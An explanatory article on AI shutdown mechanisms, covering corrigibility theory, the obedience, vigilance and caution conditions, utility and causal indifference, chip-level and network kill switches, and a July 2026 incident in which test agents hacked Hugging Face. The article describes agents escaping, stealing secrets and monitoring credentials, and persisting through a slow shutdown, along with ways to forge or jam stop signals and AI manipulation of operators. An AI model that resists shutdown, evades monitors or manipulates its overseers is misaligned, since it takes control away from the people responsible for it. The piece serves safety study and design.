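# Whether the design of AI shutdown and override mechanisms guarantees that they work

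## What a shutdown mechanism has to do, and what a guarantee would be

An AI shutdown mechanism is everything between a person's decision to stop an AI system and the system stopping: the trigger the person uses, the signal it sends, the part of the system that acts on the signal, and the result. The idea is older than the term "artificial intelligence". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) quotes a 1951 radio address in which Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines in a subservient position by "turning off the power at strategic moments".

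Nothing a kettle does beforehand affects whether its off switch will work, but an AI system may act in ways that affect whether its switch works or whether anyone wants to press it. If a system has an off switch, what else has to be true for pressing it to have the intended effect?

Shutdown differs from temporary interruption, override and correction. A shutdown ends all of the system's activity until someone decides to start it again, but it need not repair the system. A temporary interruption pauses the system, which then resumes the same task with the same aims. An override replaces or cancels one decision, as when a doctor rejects the dose that a program recommends. It has to arrive before the decision takes effect, and because the system keeps running, it can make another bad decision. A correction changes the system itself, whether in its code or in its goals.

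Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues called shutdown "a brute form of correction" in *Corrigibility* (2015), the paper that framed the problem for most later work. They studied shutdown because it was a small, tractable piece of a larger problem, and did not expect anyone to use their methods to install literal shutdown buttons.

### Why a system might avoid a stop

Soares and colleagues accept that it is easy to write a simple program that halts when someone presses a button. They see a problem with an agent that has a goal, predicts the results of its actions and picks the ones that serve the goal best. If it is capable enough, such an agent may be able to disable the shutdown code, block the button, talk the programmers out of pressing it, or build another agent that has no button.

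Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the authors of *The Off-Switch Game*, has a well-known example of why such an agent might take one of those options. In his lecture *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, a robot reasons that it must fetch the coffee, that it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, and that it must therefore disable its off switch. (It also concludes that it should Taser the other customers at Starbucks.)

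Suppose the robot scores 1 for delivering the coffee and nothing for anything else, and someone will switch it off on the way with probability p. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 1 − p. If it disables the switch first, its expected score is 1. Disabling the switch therefore gives a higher expected score for any p above zero. If doing so lowers the robot's score by c, disabling is still better whenever c is smaller than p.

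That calculation does not include fear of death. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention an opposing view, that an AI has no reason to resist being switched off unless it is explicitly programmed with a drive for self-preservation. The coffee example largely answers that view. In a public debate quoted in *Fetch The Coffee!*, Russell argued that an agent given a button that switches off the human will press it even if it has no survival instinct and "nothing except the desire to fetch the coffee successfully".

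Yann LeCun, on the other side of that debate, thought that people clever enough to build such a machine would hardly be stupid enough to give it a crude objective and no safeguards. This reasonably questions whether anyone would build the machine that the arithmetic describes, but it doesn't challenge the arithmetic. The argument assumes that the agent pursues one fixed goal, understands that a stop would defeat it, has some way to prevent the stop, and loses little by doing so. Without those premises the conclusion may not follow, so the coffee example shows a default incentive in one class of agents and does not predict what every AI system will do. But LeCun's objection assumes that the safeguards would work, which is still in doubt.

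The same reasoning applies to correcting a machine's goals. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a machine that cares only about filling the world with titanium cubes. If someone gives it a new goal, the world will end up with fewer cubes, so its present goal gives it a reason to prevent the change. The supplement comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where three of *Corrigibility*'s four authors worked. These researchers now somewhat regret having framed the problem as one of shutdown. They wanted an AI that would let people keep adjusting its preferences.

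### What a cooperative system would do

Soares and colleagues used the word "corrigible" for an agent that tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction. They listed four things as the minimum:

1. It tolerates, and preferably helps with, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive the programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
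4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new subsystems. Any agents that it builds have to be corrigible too.

These requirements go well beyond not interfering when someone presses the button. A robot that never touches its off switch, but notices a corroding wire behind it and keeps working, does not meet the third requirement. A program that halts on command after starting ten copies of itself elsewhere does not meet the fourth.

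The list is informal, though. "Attempt" in the second item refers to what the agent is trying to do, which is hard to observe from outside. The list also includes no measure of how much good would follow if a system met all four.

### The chain from request to effect

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, supplied a version that allows proofs. They describe a shutdown as a chain of five links:

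the AI's earlier action → the person's request → the AI's response → the shutdown event → the effect on people

The AI acts before anyone has asked it for anything. The person then either asks for shutdown or doesn't. Carey and Everitt call this choice H, where H = 0 is a request to shut down. The AI then chooses how to respond. The next variable, S, is the shutdown event, where S = 0 means that both the system and every subagent (any other program or agent the system started) have stopped. The last variable, U, is the person's utility, a number for how good the outcome is for them, where zero is neutral.

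The distinction between the AI's response and the shutdown event matters because a system can respond correctly to the request and still fail to stop, for example if it has already handed part of its job to an agent that ignores such requests. The model also covers the opposite case, in which the request shuts the system down directly and the AI's response makes no difference, as when someone pulls the plug on a robot. Even then the first link matters, since the robot may have acted before anyone reached the plug.

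The model covers a single yes-or-no request. For a system that runs for months, Carey and Everitt suggest treating each moment as a separate shutdown problem, in which everything the AI did before then counts as the earlier action.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt's three conditions on the chain all concern the AI's policy, which is the complete rule it uses to choose its actions.

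*Obedience* means that the system, with any subagents, shuts down whenever someone tells it to:

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

The "do" marks an intervention, which means we suppose the request arrives whether or not the person would otherwise have made it. Without the "do", a system could pass by preventing any request from being made, because it would then have none to disobey. Carey and Everitt call the version without it obedience "on distribution" and treat it as a weaker property.

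*Vigilance* belongs to the person. A person is vigilant if they ask for shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, letting the system continue would have a worse expected result than stopping it. Asking too often is allowed, so somebody who always asks for shutdown is perfectly vigilant. The definition measures the expected result against what the AI will in fact do, and the person's own opinion of it doesn't count. Someone whom the AI has lulled into trust can therefore fail to be vigilant without being careless. (People also fail to give the order for reasons that have nothing to do with the AI.)

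*Caution* requires an AI to act so that shutting it down would leave people no worse than neutral on average: E[U if S = 0] ≥ 0. Without this requirement, an AI could obey every request and hide nothing, yet make itself so indispensable that stopping it would be a disaster. A vigilant person would then never ask it to shut down.

Together the three conditions ensure that the expected result is no worse than neutral. The proof takes only a few steps:

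- Sort everything the person might observe into two groups: situations where stopping has a better expected result than continuing, and situations where it doesn't.
- Wherever stopping is better, a vigilant person asks for it and an obedient system stops. The result is then exactly the result of a shutdown.
- Everywhere else, continuing is at least as good as stopping. That is how the sorting worked.
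- So across all situations, weighted by how likely each one is, the expected result is at least as good as if the system had always shut down.
- By caution, always shutting down gives zero or better. The expected result is therefore zero or better.

Carey and Everitt's running example is a chatbot that its makers have trained to keep people talking. A given user is equally likely to value the conversation or not. The chatbot can manipulate the user or leave them alone, and in this toy model manipulation simply flips the request, so that users who want to stop ask to go on and the other way round. The chatbot then either stops or continues, perhaps by opening a new chat window. A conversation that continues is worth +1 to a user who values it and −1 to one who doesn't, and a conversation that stops is worth 0. Working through the equations for four possible policies gives these results:

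| What the chatbot does | User values the chat | User doesn't | Average | Condition broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the user alone and obeys | +1 | 0 | +1/2 | none |
| Leaves the user alone and always continues | +1 | −1 | 0 | obedience |
| Manipulates the user and obeys | 0 | −1 | −1/2 | vigilance |
| Manipulates the user and does the opposite of the request | +1 | 0 | +1/2 | obedience |

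The manipulative chatbot that obeys is the case to remember. Its off switch works every single time, and it still has the worst average in the table, because the wrong people are pressing the switch. (Caution never fails here, since stopping a chat costs nothing.)

The chatbot in the last row defies every instruction but works out what the user really wants and delivers it, and it scores as well as the obedient one. So the three conditions are enough for a good average result, but they aren't necessary. The user has still lost control in that case, and if they had simply wanted the chatbot to do as they asked, it would have failed them every time.

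Carey and Everitt argue that obedience, one of the three conditions, covers the 2015 list's items on assisting with shutdown, keeping the safety measures working and subagents. The three conditions only partly cover manipulation. A system that meets them cannot use threats or deception to avoid shutdown, but it could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as the benefits outweighed the harm. This seems a large gap, but the conditions concern only behaviour and its consequences, so a tester doesn't need to look inside the system or guess at its intentions.

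Carey and Everitt also state that a system meets the conditions only for a particular person in a particular interaction. If someone less attentive takes over the same switch, the proof may no longer apply, even though the system hasn't changed.

### Three things people call a guarantee

A guarantee that an off switch will work may be based on physics, a proof or a record of trials. These are different kinds of guarantee, and much confusion comes from mistaking one for another.

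A physical guarantee is a design that makes any outcome other than shutdown impossible. A processor can't compute without electricity, so if the whole system runs on one machine with one power supply, opening the circuit stops it, however clever the program is and whatever its aims. This guarantee depends on the whole system being confined to that machine. Carey and Everitt remark that pulling the plug suits simple systems but may achieve little once a system has outsourced its work to other agents.

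A theorem guarantees that the mechanism has its effect provided that the stated assumptions hold. This is stronger than any engineering promise because it allows no exceptions under those assumptions, but it guarantees nothing if they are even slightly false. Carey and Everitt show that for any lapse in vigilance, however rare, there are possible human values under which the expected result is arbitrarily bad. A person who is vigilant 99 per cent of the time may be quite safe in practice, but that depends on what happens in the remaining 1 per cent, which their theorem does not cover.

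The third kind is a measured failure rate. Somebody presses the button many times under known conditions and counts how often the system keeps running. The count includes failures from causes that no theorem lists, such as a dirty contact. It can never establish obedience as Carey and Everitt define it, which requires a probability of exactly 1, even for requests in circumstances that have never arisen. After 1,000 presses without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, and that limit holds only if future presses resemble the ones in the test.

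A failure rate alone also doesn't distinguish safe failures from dangerous ones. A mechanism *fails safe* if its failure leaves the system in a harmless state. In a typical lift, springs press the brake shut and an electric current holds it open, so a power cut closes the brake and the car stays where it is. A mechanism *fails dangerously* if its failure lets a hazard continue or creates a new one. If a smoke alarm has a dead battery, a fire can keep burning while the alarm stays as silent as it would if there were no fire.

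An AI system that runs until it receives a stop order will keep running if the cable carrying that order is cut. A default-off system runs only while it keeps receiving permission, so a cut cable stops it. Default-off is safer only where stopping is harmless. A lift can wait between floors for an hour, but a hospital ventilator cannot stop every time a wire comes loose, so its designers have to find some other harmless state for it to fall back on.

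## Stopping an AI from outside: power, chips, networks and software

A stop from outside acts on something an AI system needs to run, such as electricity, chips, a network link or the program that carries out its commands. It does not depend on the system's cooperation, so the coffee robot's reasoning makes no difference as long as the stop reaches everything the system is using and the system has not already tampered with the stop mechanism. The operator can send a stop order or use a default-off design, in which the system stops if the operator withholds permission.

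The dead man's handle on a train is a default-off mechanism that brakes the train if the driver lets go. In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (September 2026), Hall quotes Mark Nitzberg, executive director of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, who suggests building default-off into every data-centre chip: "Every minute, some message must come in." If no message comes, the chip does not operate.

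### A permission that lasts 60 seconds

On a literal reading of Nitzberg's minute, a controller in the operator's office sends a server one permission message every 60 seconds. A timer on the server counts down from 60 seconds, and each valid message resets it (a real timer would allow a little extra for delays). If the timer reaches zero, a relay opens and cuts power to the processors.

To stop the system, an operator tells the controller to stop sending permissions. The system then runs until the last permission expires, which takes up to a minute, or half a minute on average if the decision comes at a random moment. A stop order sent over a working line would take a fraction of a second. The permission design is slower, but it works better when something breaks.

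If a digger cuts the cable between the office and the server, the timer runs out and the system stops within a minute, so the design fails safe. With the stop-order design, the system keeps running because the order can't reach it, and the operator might not discover the cut until they try to stop the system.

A power cut at the server stops the processors under either design. A power cut at the office stops the controller from sending signals, so the permission design shuts the server down, while the stop-order design leaves it running because the controller can't send the order. Under the permission design, the timer has to start at zero when power returns to the server. If it starts at 60, anyone who can switch the server off and on can keep it working in one-minute bursts without permission.

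In the permission design, an attacker who can forge the controller's renewal messages can keep the server running after the operator has stopped sending them, which is a dangerous failure. Unless each message works only once, the attacker can replay an old one instead of forging a new one. In the stop-order design, the only message worth forging is "stop", so a forgery halts a system that the operator wanted to keep running.

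A controller crash can be safe or dangerous. If the whole program dies, it sends nothing and the server stops, which is safe. But one part of the controller listens to the operator and another sends the messages, and a crash may freeze only the part that listens. The controller then keeps sending permission every minute, even though the operator is pressing the button, and from the server's end this looks the same as normal operation. A partial remedy is to let the controller send a message only after a fresh signal from the part that listens. The timer can also freeze, in which case it never reaches zero. A designer can guard against this by making the timer send a steady pulse to hold the relay closed, so that the relay opens if the timer freezes.

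The permission design can also cause accidental stops. If one permission message in 10,000 goes missing, a server that needs one every minute, or 1,440 a day, will stop by accident about once a week. Engineers can make these stops very rare by letting each permission last three minutes while still renewing it every minute, but a deliberate stop can then take up to three minutes.

Companies can already get a mild form of default-off from their cloud providers. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends giving agents credentials that expire, so that they "don't operate in perpetuity". An agent whose credentials have expired can no longer open the company's databases, but its program may still be running and can do anything that doesn't require credentials.

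### Where a stop can act

Where a stop acts determines what it halts besides the AI. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, November 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts possible stops into "intervention levels", from the hardware and buildings an AI runs on to the software through which it acts. Each level has at least one "intervention owner", who has the technical control to carry out the stop. This might not be the company that developed or owns the AI, which matters for the kill-switch bills and orders that prompted the analysis.

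Applied to five common levels, the scheme looks roughly like this:

| Level | Who usually controls it | Narrow stop | Broad stop | What else the broad stop halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | The chip's owner or a cloud company | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect every chip in a cluster | All other work on those chips |
| Data centre | The company that runs the site | Switch off one server | Cut power to the whole site | Every other customer's computing there |
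| Network | The site's network staff or an internet provider | Block one address | Cut the links between many addresses | Ordinary traffic on those links |
| Model service | The company that offers the model | Suspend one account | Withdraw the model from everybody | Every product that relies on the model |
| Software around the agent | The organisation that uses the agent | End one agent's run | Disable the software for all agents | Useful work by the other agents |

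Responders should use the least disruptive stop that works, but finding it takes information. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model through its normal service, the provider can block an address or restrict the account's access. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge is much harder to deal with, and Feldgoise and colleagues expect that stopping it may take several broad measures and more coordination. Responders first have to work out where the incident is coming from, which stop would end it with the least disruption, who owns that stop and how to reach them. If the agent is running on someone else's servers, a company that unplugs all its own will disrupt its customers without stopping the agent. Responders also need a way to check that the stop worked.

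### Off-switches built into chips

A stop order is especially unreliable when the target is a chip that someone has hidden. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) gives the reason: there is no dependable way to send an "off" signal to chips in unknown locations, behind physical shielding and with no internet connection. The paper therefore proposes a permission design. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, mixed in with the circuits that do the computing, so that every critical path for data needs authorisation. Each block works independently:

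1. The block generates a nonce, which is a number it will use only once, and sends it to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
2. If the authoriser approves, it uses a key to produce a licence for that specific request.
3. The block checks the licence and switches on the essential circuits that it guards.
4. Once the authorisation is no longer recent, the block switches those circuits off until a new licence arrives.

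The key and the nonce address the forgery problem in the 60-second example. An attacker without the key cannot make a licence, and an old licence is useless because it was issued for an old nonce. The thousands of blocks make it harder to tamper physically with the chip, since disabling one block leaves all the others still requiring permission.

A chip's licence does not depend on what the chip is computing, so a misbehaving AI can keep running on licensed chips until someone finds out which ones it is using and refuses to renew their licences. Shutdown at every other level requires the same investigation.

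How quickly a chip can be stopped also depends on the length of its licence. RAND, an American research organisation, proposed licences that run out after a certain number of calculations. *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (Center for Data Innovation, 2024), which opposes the idea, explains that the chip would then need another licence from its manufacturer or from a third party such as the US government. Suppose a licence covers 10²¹ calculations and the chip performs 10¹⁵ a second. At full speed the licence lasts a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, and at half speed it lasts twice as long. That may be quick enough to make a smuggled chip worthless, which was RAND's purpose, but it is far too slow for an emergency.

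*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses offline licensing of this kind alongside location verification, in which a chip reports where it is. People often confuse the two. CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports location checks, points out that the software could not disable a chip or slow it down, and that the chip would keep working even if someone moved it. A location report could help people find the right chips to stop, but they would still need a way to stop them.

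Much about chip-level switches remains unproven. Thousands of blocks might withstand a well-funded laboratory that has the chip and plenty of time, or they might share a flaw that opens all of them at once. Finding out will require testing manufactured chips against determined attackers. The Indian Express (2026) reports that such changes to chip designs could take years because they must not compromise performance. They also would not affect chips already installed in data centres.

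### Why there may be no single plug

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, told Hall that a local cut-off switch is "probably technically trivial", since "you literally unplug a cable". He said a global one would be "almost impossible".

An AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run it. A large service may run many identical copies at once, so switching off one machine just sends its users to another. Data centres also have backup systems to save their workloads in an outage, according to The Indian Express. A deliberate power cut will trigger these backups just as an accidental one does, unless someone disables them too.

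A switch that ends an agent's program does not stop its subagents unless the operator either controls something that all of them need or has a record of everything the agent started.

If a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can download them and run the model on their own machines. Those copies will keep running even if the developer closes its own service. An opinion piece in Gulf News makes this distinction for businesses, and warns that a quiet dashboard may make a problem seem over while connected services are still working through earlier instructions. Only the people who control the other machines can stop the copies running on them, and there may be thousands of these people, in countries that disagree about whether to do so. Jason Rebholz, who runs the security company Evoke, told IT Brew that a universal switch would be like trying to "shut down the internet globally".

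A company can still halt a system that runs only on its own servers, but it has to know that the system runs only there.

### Cutting an agent off from its model

Most AI agents run in two places, which makes them easier to stop. A program on one computer keeps track of the task and carries out actions, such as running a command or sending an email. The model that chooses those actions usually runs on other machines. At each step, the program sends the model a record of what has happened so far, and the model returns the next action. If somebody cuts the connection, the program has no new actions to perform, even if nobody has found it or shut it down.

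The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends preparing for such a cut. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* dates the agency's advice to 20 August 2026 and describes it as interim, with formal guidance to follow. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the agency tells organisations that they should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent's activity immediately. It adds that, besides stopping the AI process, they may need controls that rapidly restrict network access and interrupt communication between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models.

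Much of the NCSC's other advice would make such a stop easier to target. It recommends giving each agent its own identity, distinct from any human user's, which would let an operator cut off one agent without locking out staff. It also recommends giving credentials the shortest workable lifetime and closing network access by default, so that there are few routes to cut when stopping an agent. Finally, it suggests that organisations consider running early experiments during office hours, when more people are around to watch.

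Cutting an agent's link to its model may not stop everything the agent has set up. A script it has scheduled to run every night will still run, because the script doesn't need a model. An agent with access to a second model may switch to that one. At the strictest of the NCSC's four levels of network restriction, the model is hosted locally and there is no external connection, so the link to cut is inside the organisation's own building.

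### July 2026: how long one stop took

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The published reports describe in unusual detail what it takes to stop agents acting outside their operator's control.

OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble weeks before the Hugging Face breach. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a run of ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn security flaws into working attacks. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it. Testing resumed on 7 July, and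 the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier episodes as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. On 27 June, at least, a better shutdown mechanism would have made no difference, because someone considered stopping the run and decided against it.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes many thousands of actions spread across a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. The company did not know whose model was behind them. It could protect only its own systems, so it closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the stolen credentials. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on Hugging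 Face's infrastructure when the two companies' teams made contact. But the agents were still active inside OpenAI's network on 19 July.

OpenAI's side of the shutdown went as follows, with exact times in UTC:

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual activity |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the active ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July, first hours | They end six groups of programs that the agents had created, remove 22 administrator accounts and disable 311 software repositories that agents were using to exchange messages |
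| 20 July | OpenAI blocks any new ExploitGym run |
| By 23 July | Staff report that all work involving the model's family has shut down, and OpenAI locks away the weights |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved, and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | Staff find one more version from the same family and shut it down |

Responders first tried to stop the runs five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. During that time, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from an internal store. At 17:34, three minutes before the responders began, one agent finished the hacking challenge that the test had set it.

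Most of the work in the remaining ten days was finding what still had to be shut down. Responders had to deal with the running tests, the programs and accounts that the agents had made for themselves, the possibility of new runs, and then every saved version of the model. On 23 July staff believed that the whole model family was off, but six days later they found that one version was still on. OpenAI describes that version as low-traffic, which may be why nobody had noticed it.

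These dates come from OpenAI's own account. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the incident, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period ended before the shutdown began.

OpenAI has since changed its rules so that the most severe alerts from its new system for monitoring models' reasoning page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. Under such a rule, a page sent at 12:03 on 19 July would have led to a pause by 12:33. The company is also building tools to halt tests across the whole organisation by type of agent or task, and a system that would end a test automatically if the people it pages don't answer. OpenAI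 believes its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it reached that view in hindsight.

### Attacks on the switch, and false alarms

Attackers can use a mechanism that stops an AI system to harm the people who rely on it. How they would do so depends on whether the system needs continued permission to run or runs until it receives a stop order. An attacker can halt a permission-based system by jamming the messages, but must forge permission to keep it running against its operator's wishes. With stop orders, jamming keeps the system running and a forged order halts it. Requiring permission, so that the system is off by default, therefore protects better against someone who wants to keep a dangerous AI running, but less well against a saboteur who wants to shut down a hospital's software.

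Designers can ease this trade-off by using several controllers. If either of two controllers can renew the system's permission to run, the system survives the loss of one, but a thief needs only one key to keep it running. If both must approve, the thief needs two keys, but the failure of either controller stops the system. Requiring approval from any two of three controllers means that one failure doesn't stop the system and one stolen key can't keep it running. This arrangement doesn't help if all three controllers run the same flawed software. An attacker also gains more by capturing a switch that controls more systems, so a single authority that licensed every advanced chip would be a very valuable target.

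The attacker may also be the AI itself. The secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and a tool from the same monitoring system had raised the alert less than three hours earlier. Stealing a credential is not the same as disabling a sensor, but an AI that can access the monitoring system may be able to delay the order to stop. OpenAI concluded that security controls should be independent of one another and that companies should assume models may attack the controls themselves. For a shutdown mechanism, that means keeping its accounts, keys and network connections separate from anything the AI can use.

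Even the suspicion of a hidden switch can cause problems for a chipmaker. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged "backdoor security risks" in its H20 chips. The regulator cited claims that someone could use the chips to track their users or disable the chips remotely. CSIS argues that the more buyers associate American chips with built-in enforcement, the more room foreign competitors will have. If buyers choose those competitors, a switch built into American chips will control fewer of the world's chips.

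False alarms can also hurt defenders. When Hugging Face began analysing the July attack, it sent records of the agents' commands to commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model with openly released weights, on its own machines, where no provider could block it. Open weights let the company continue its investigation, but they would also make a dangerous model hard to recall.

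OpenAI's 30-minute rule allows some false alarms in exchange for stopping sooner. That is reasonable for a test, which can start again the next morning. A false alarm would do much more harm if banks and hospitals were using the model at the time, and the staff on call would have the same 30 minutes to decide.

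## Removing the reason to resist or seek a stop

The coffee robot disables its switch because a stop would lower its expected score. If its designers could give it a goal under which a stop cost it nothing, it would have no reason to interfere with cables, permission messages or operators. Most attempts to write such a goal work on the agent's utility function, the rule that gives each outcome a number, which the agent tries to make as high as it can on average. (Other designs leave the AI unsure what people want, as in the off-switch game, or without a preference about when it stops.)

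Soares and colleagues advise against the obvious change, which is to subtract points if the agent deceives the programmers, blocks the button or builds another agent that has no button. A penalised agent would still score more by staying on, so it would have a reason to search for ways of influencing the programmers that the written definition of "deception" misses. They think it unwise to build a machine that runs such a search, even if the search seems certain to fail. They compare the penalty to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns the bread, when a sensible engineer would redesign the toaster.

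### Five requirements for a button

Soares and colleagues study a very short story. The agent acts once, the programmers press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers have already written two utility functions. The normal utility, Uₙ, scores the ordinary task and may contain mistakes. The shutdown utility, Uₛ, scores how well the agent has shut down. The problem is to combine them into one function U, the agent's own score, that does the following:

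1. U gives the agent a reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no reason to prevent the press.
3. U gives it no reason to press the button itself or to get anyone else to press it.
4. U gives it a reason to build subagents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises Uₙ.

The third requirement matters even though an agent that switches itself off seems harmless. People press a shutdown button when something alarms them, so an agent that has an incentive to be shut down but can't reach the button could do something alarming to make them press it.

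### Compensating the agent for a stop

Suppose the task is worth 10, shutting down properly is worth 2, and the chance of a press is 0.3. The simplest way to combine the two functions is to use Uₙ if nobody presses the button and Uₛ if somebody does. The agent then expects

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6

If it disables the button, it expects 10. Disabling therefore gains it 2.4, and it will do so at any cost below that.

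Making shutdown more attractive can instead give an agent a reason to seek it. If shutting down scores 15, an agent that leaves the button alone expects 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 15 = 11.5, while one that ensures the button is pressed gets 15. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent will accept a loss to make a press less likely if the shutdown score is low enough, and to make one more likely if the score is high enough. In this example, the agent has no preference only if shutting down scores exactly 10.

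Setting the shutdown score at 10 in advance will not keep a designer safe for long. If the agent wins the lottery and can now expect 100 from its task, it again gains by resisting shutdown, and if its expected score falls below 10, it gains by getting itself switched off.

*Utility indifference*, a technique that Stuart Armstrong devised, recalculates the balance as the agent goes along. After the agent takes an action a, its score is:

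- Uₙ, if nobody presses the button
- Uₛ + f(a), if somebody does

where f(a) = E[Uₙ if no press, given a] − E[Uₛ if press, given a].

The term f(a) compensates the agent when the button is pressed. It equals the score the agent would have expected from its task without a press, minus the score it expects for shutting down. In the example, this is 10 − 2 = 8, so the agent gets 2 + 8 = 10 if somebody presses the button and 10 from the task if nobody does. The agent gains nothing by disabling the button, so even a tiny loss of score from doing so is enough to deter it.

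The agent still shuts down when someone presses the button. By then its first action has already fixed the compensation, so it can raise its score only by doing well on Uₛ, which means shutting down. Until someone presses the button, it behaves exactly like an agent that maximizes only Uₙ and assigns zero probability to a press.

### What an indifferent agent neglects

That false certainty causes most of the problems. Suppose maintaining the button lowers the agent's task score from 10 to 9.9. If the agent maintains it, the compensation adjusts to 7.9, and the agent expects 9.9 whether or not anybody presses the button. If it skips the upkeep, it expects 10, so it lets the button decay even though it has no reason to disable it.

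Subagents cause a worse version of the same problem. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a construction project and writes the software for its heavy machinery. Say that leaving out the stop function is worth 0.01 to the agent, and that the programmers anticipated this and wrote Uₛ to give −1,000 if machinery keeps running after a press. The compensation then rises from 8 to 1,010.01, so the agent expects 10.01 whether or not there is a press, and it builds machinery that nobody can stop. A harsher penalty in Uₛ doesn't help, because the compensation rises to cancel it. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent makes this choice however small the gain and however large the damage to its ability to shut down.

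Soares and colleagues doubt that a small repair could fix this, because the refund is also what makes the agent indifferent to whether the button is pressed. The fourth and fifth requirements conflict, since an agent that acts exactly as its task demands until somebody presses the button can't also spend part of its effort on staying stoppable. Telling it to put staying stoppable above everything else wouldn't solve the problem, because it might then spend its resources on repeatedly checking that it could stop if asked. They say Armstrong's version of the technique avoids the subagent failure, but its agents still act on false beliefs and can take bad gambles as a result.

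A coin-toss example shows how odd those beliefs can get. The agent scores 10 if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5, but it could instead build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The agent judges each plan by its average score across the cases where the button isn't pressed, and with the arm in place, the coin lands heads in all of those cases. So it expects 10 and builds the arm. The coin still lands tails half the time, but the compensation then scores the agent as though it had landed heads. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit itself to destructive acts after any bad luck, so that people would press it. Soares and colleagues think this violates the third requirement.

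The compensation also gives the agent no reason to keep people informed. Carey and Everitt construct a case in which an AI gains by manipulating its operator, who would prefer a shutdown half the time. A manipulated operator sometimes fails to request one, and each missed shutdown lowers the operator's result by 4. The indifferent AI manipulates the operator, then obeys any request it receives. The operator's average result is −1/4, compared with 0 if the AI had shut down instead.

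### Preparing for a request without steering it

*Causal indifference*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, asks the agent to imagine two worlds. In one of them something beyond its influence sets the person's request to "continue", and in the other it sets the request to "stop". The agent chooses the policy with the highest total:

E[Uₙ | do(H = 1)] + E[Uₛ | do(H = 0)]

H is again the person's request, where 0 means "stop", and "do" again marks an intervention. The agent can't change the request in either world, so it gains nothing by trying to block or provoke a request to stop. But it will have to stop in one of these worlds, and it does better there if it has prepared to stop.

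Carey and Everitt use a shutdown utility of 0 if everything stops and −k if anything keeps running. In the upkeep example, the agent expects 9.9 + 0 if it maintains the button and 10 − k if it lets the button decay, because the order then no longer gets through. The agent therefore does the upkeep whenever k is more than 0.1. It also gives its construction machinery a stop function whenever k is more than 0.01. The agent gains nothing from the coin trick, because setting the request to "continue" has no effect on how the coin lands. It expects 5 from the coin with or without the arm.

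Causal indifference gives the agent a reason to maintain only what matters after a shutdown request, such as the wire that carries the request. A warning light that tells the operator something is wrong matters before the request. The agent has no reason to maintain it, because the request is already settled in both imagined worlds. For the same reason, the manipulative AI in Carey and Everitt's counterexample still chooses exactly the same policy under causal indifference.

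Carey and Everitt prove that each technique works under certain conditions if k is large enough. They state these conditions using the terms of the three above: vigilance (the person asks for a stop whenever continuing would be worse), obedience and caution.

| | Utility indifference | Causal indifference |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance | The person stays vigilant after any early action that is best for the task when no stop request comes | The person stays vigilant under the policy that the agent ends up choosing |
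| Ability to stop | Every such early action leaves the agent some way to obey | At least one fully obedient policy exists |
| Requests | Under every policy, the person might ask for a stop and might not | No condition |
| Caution | Every available policy is cautious | The chosen policy is cautious |
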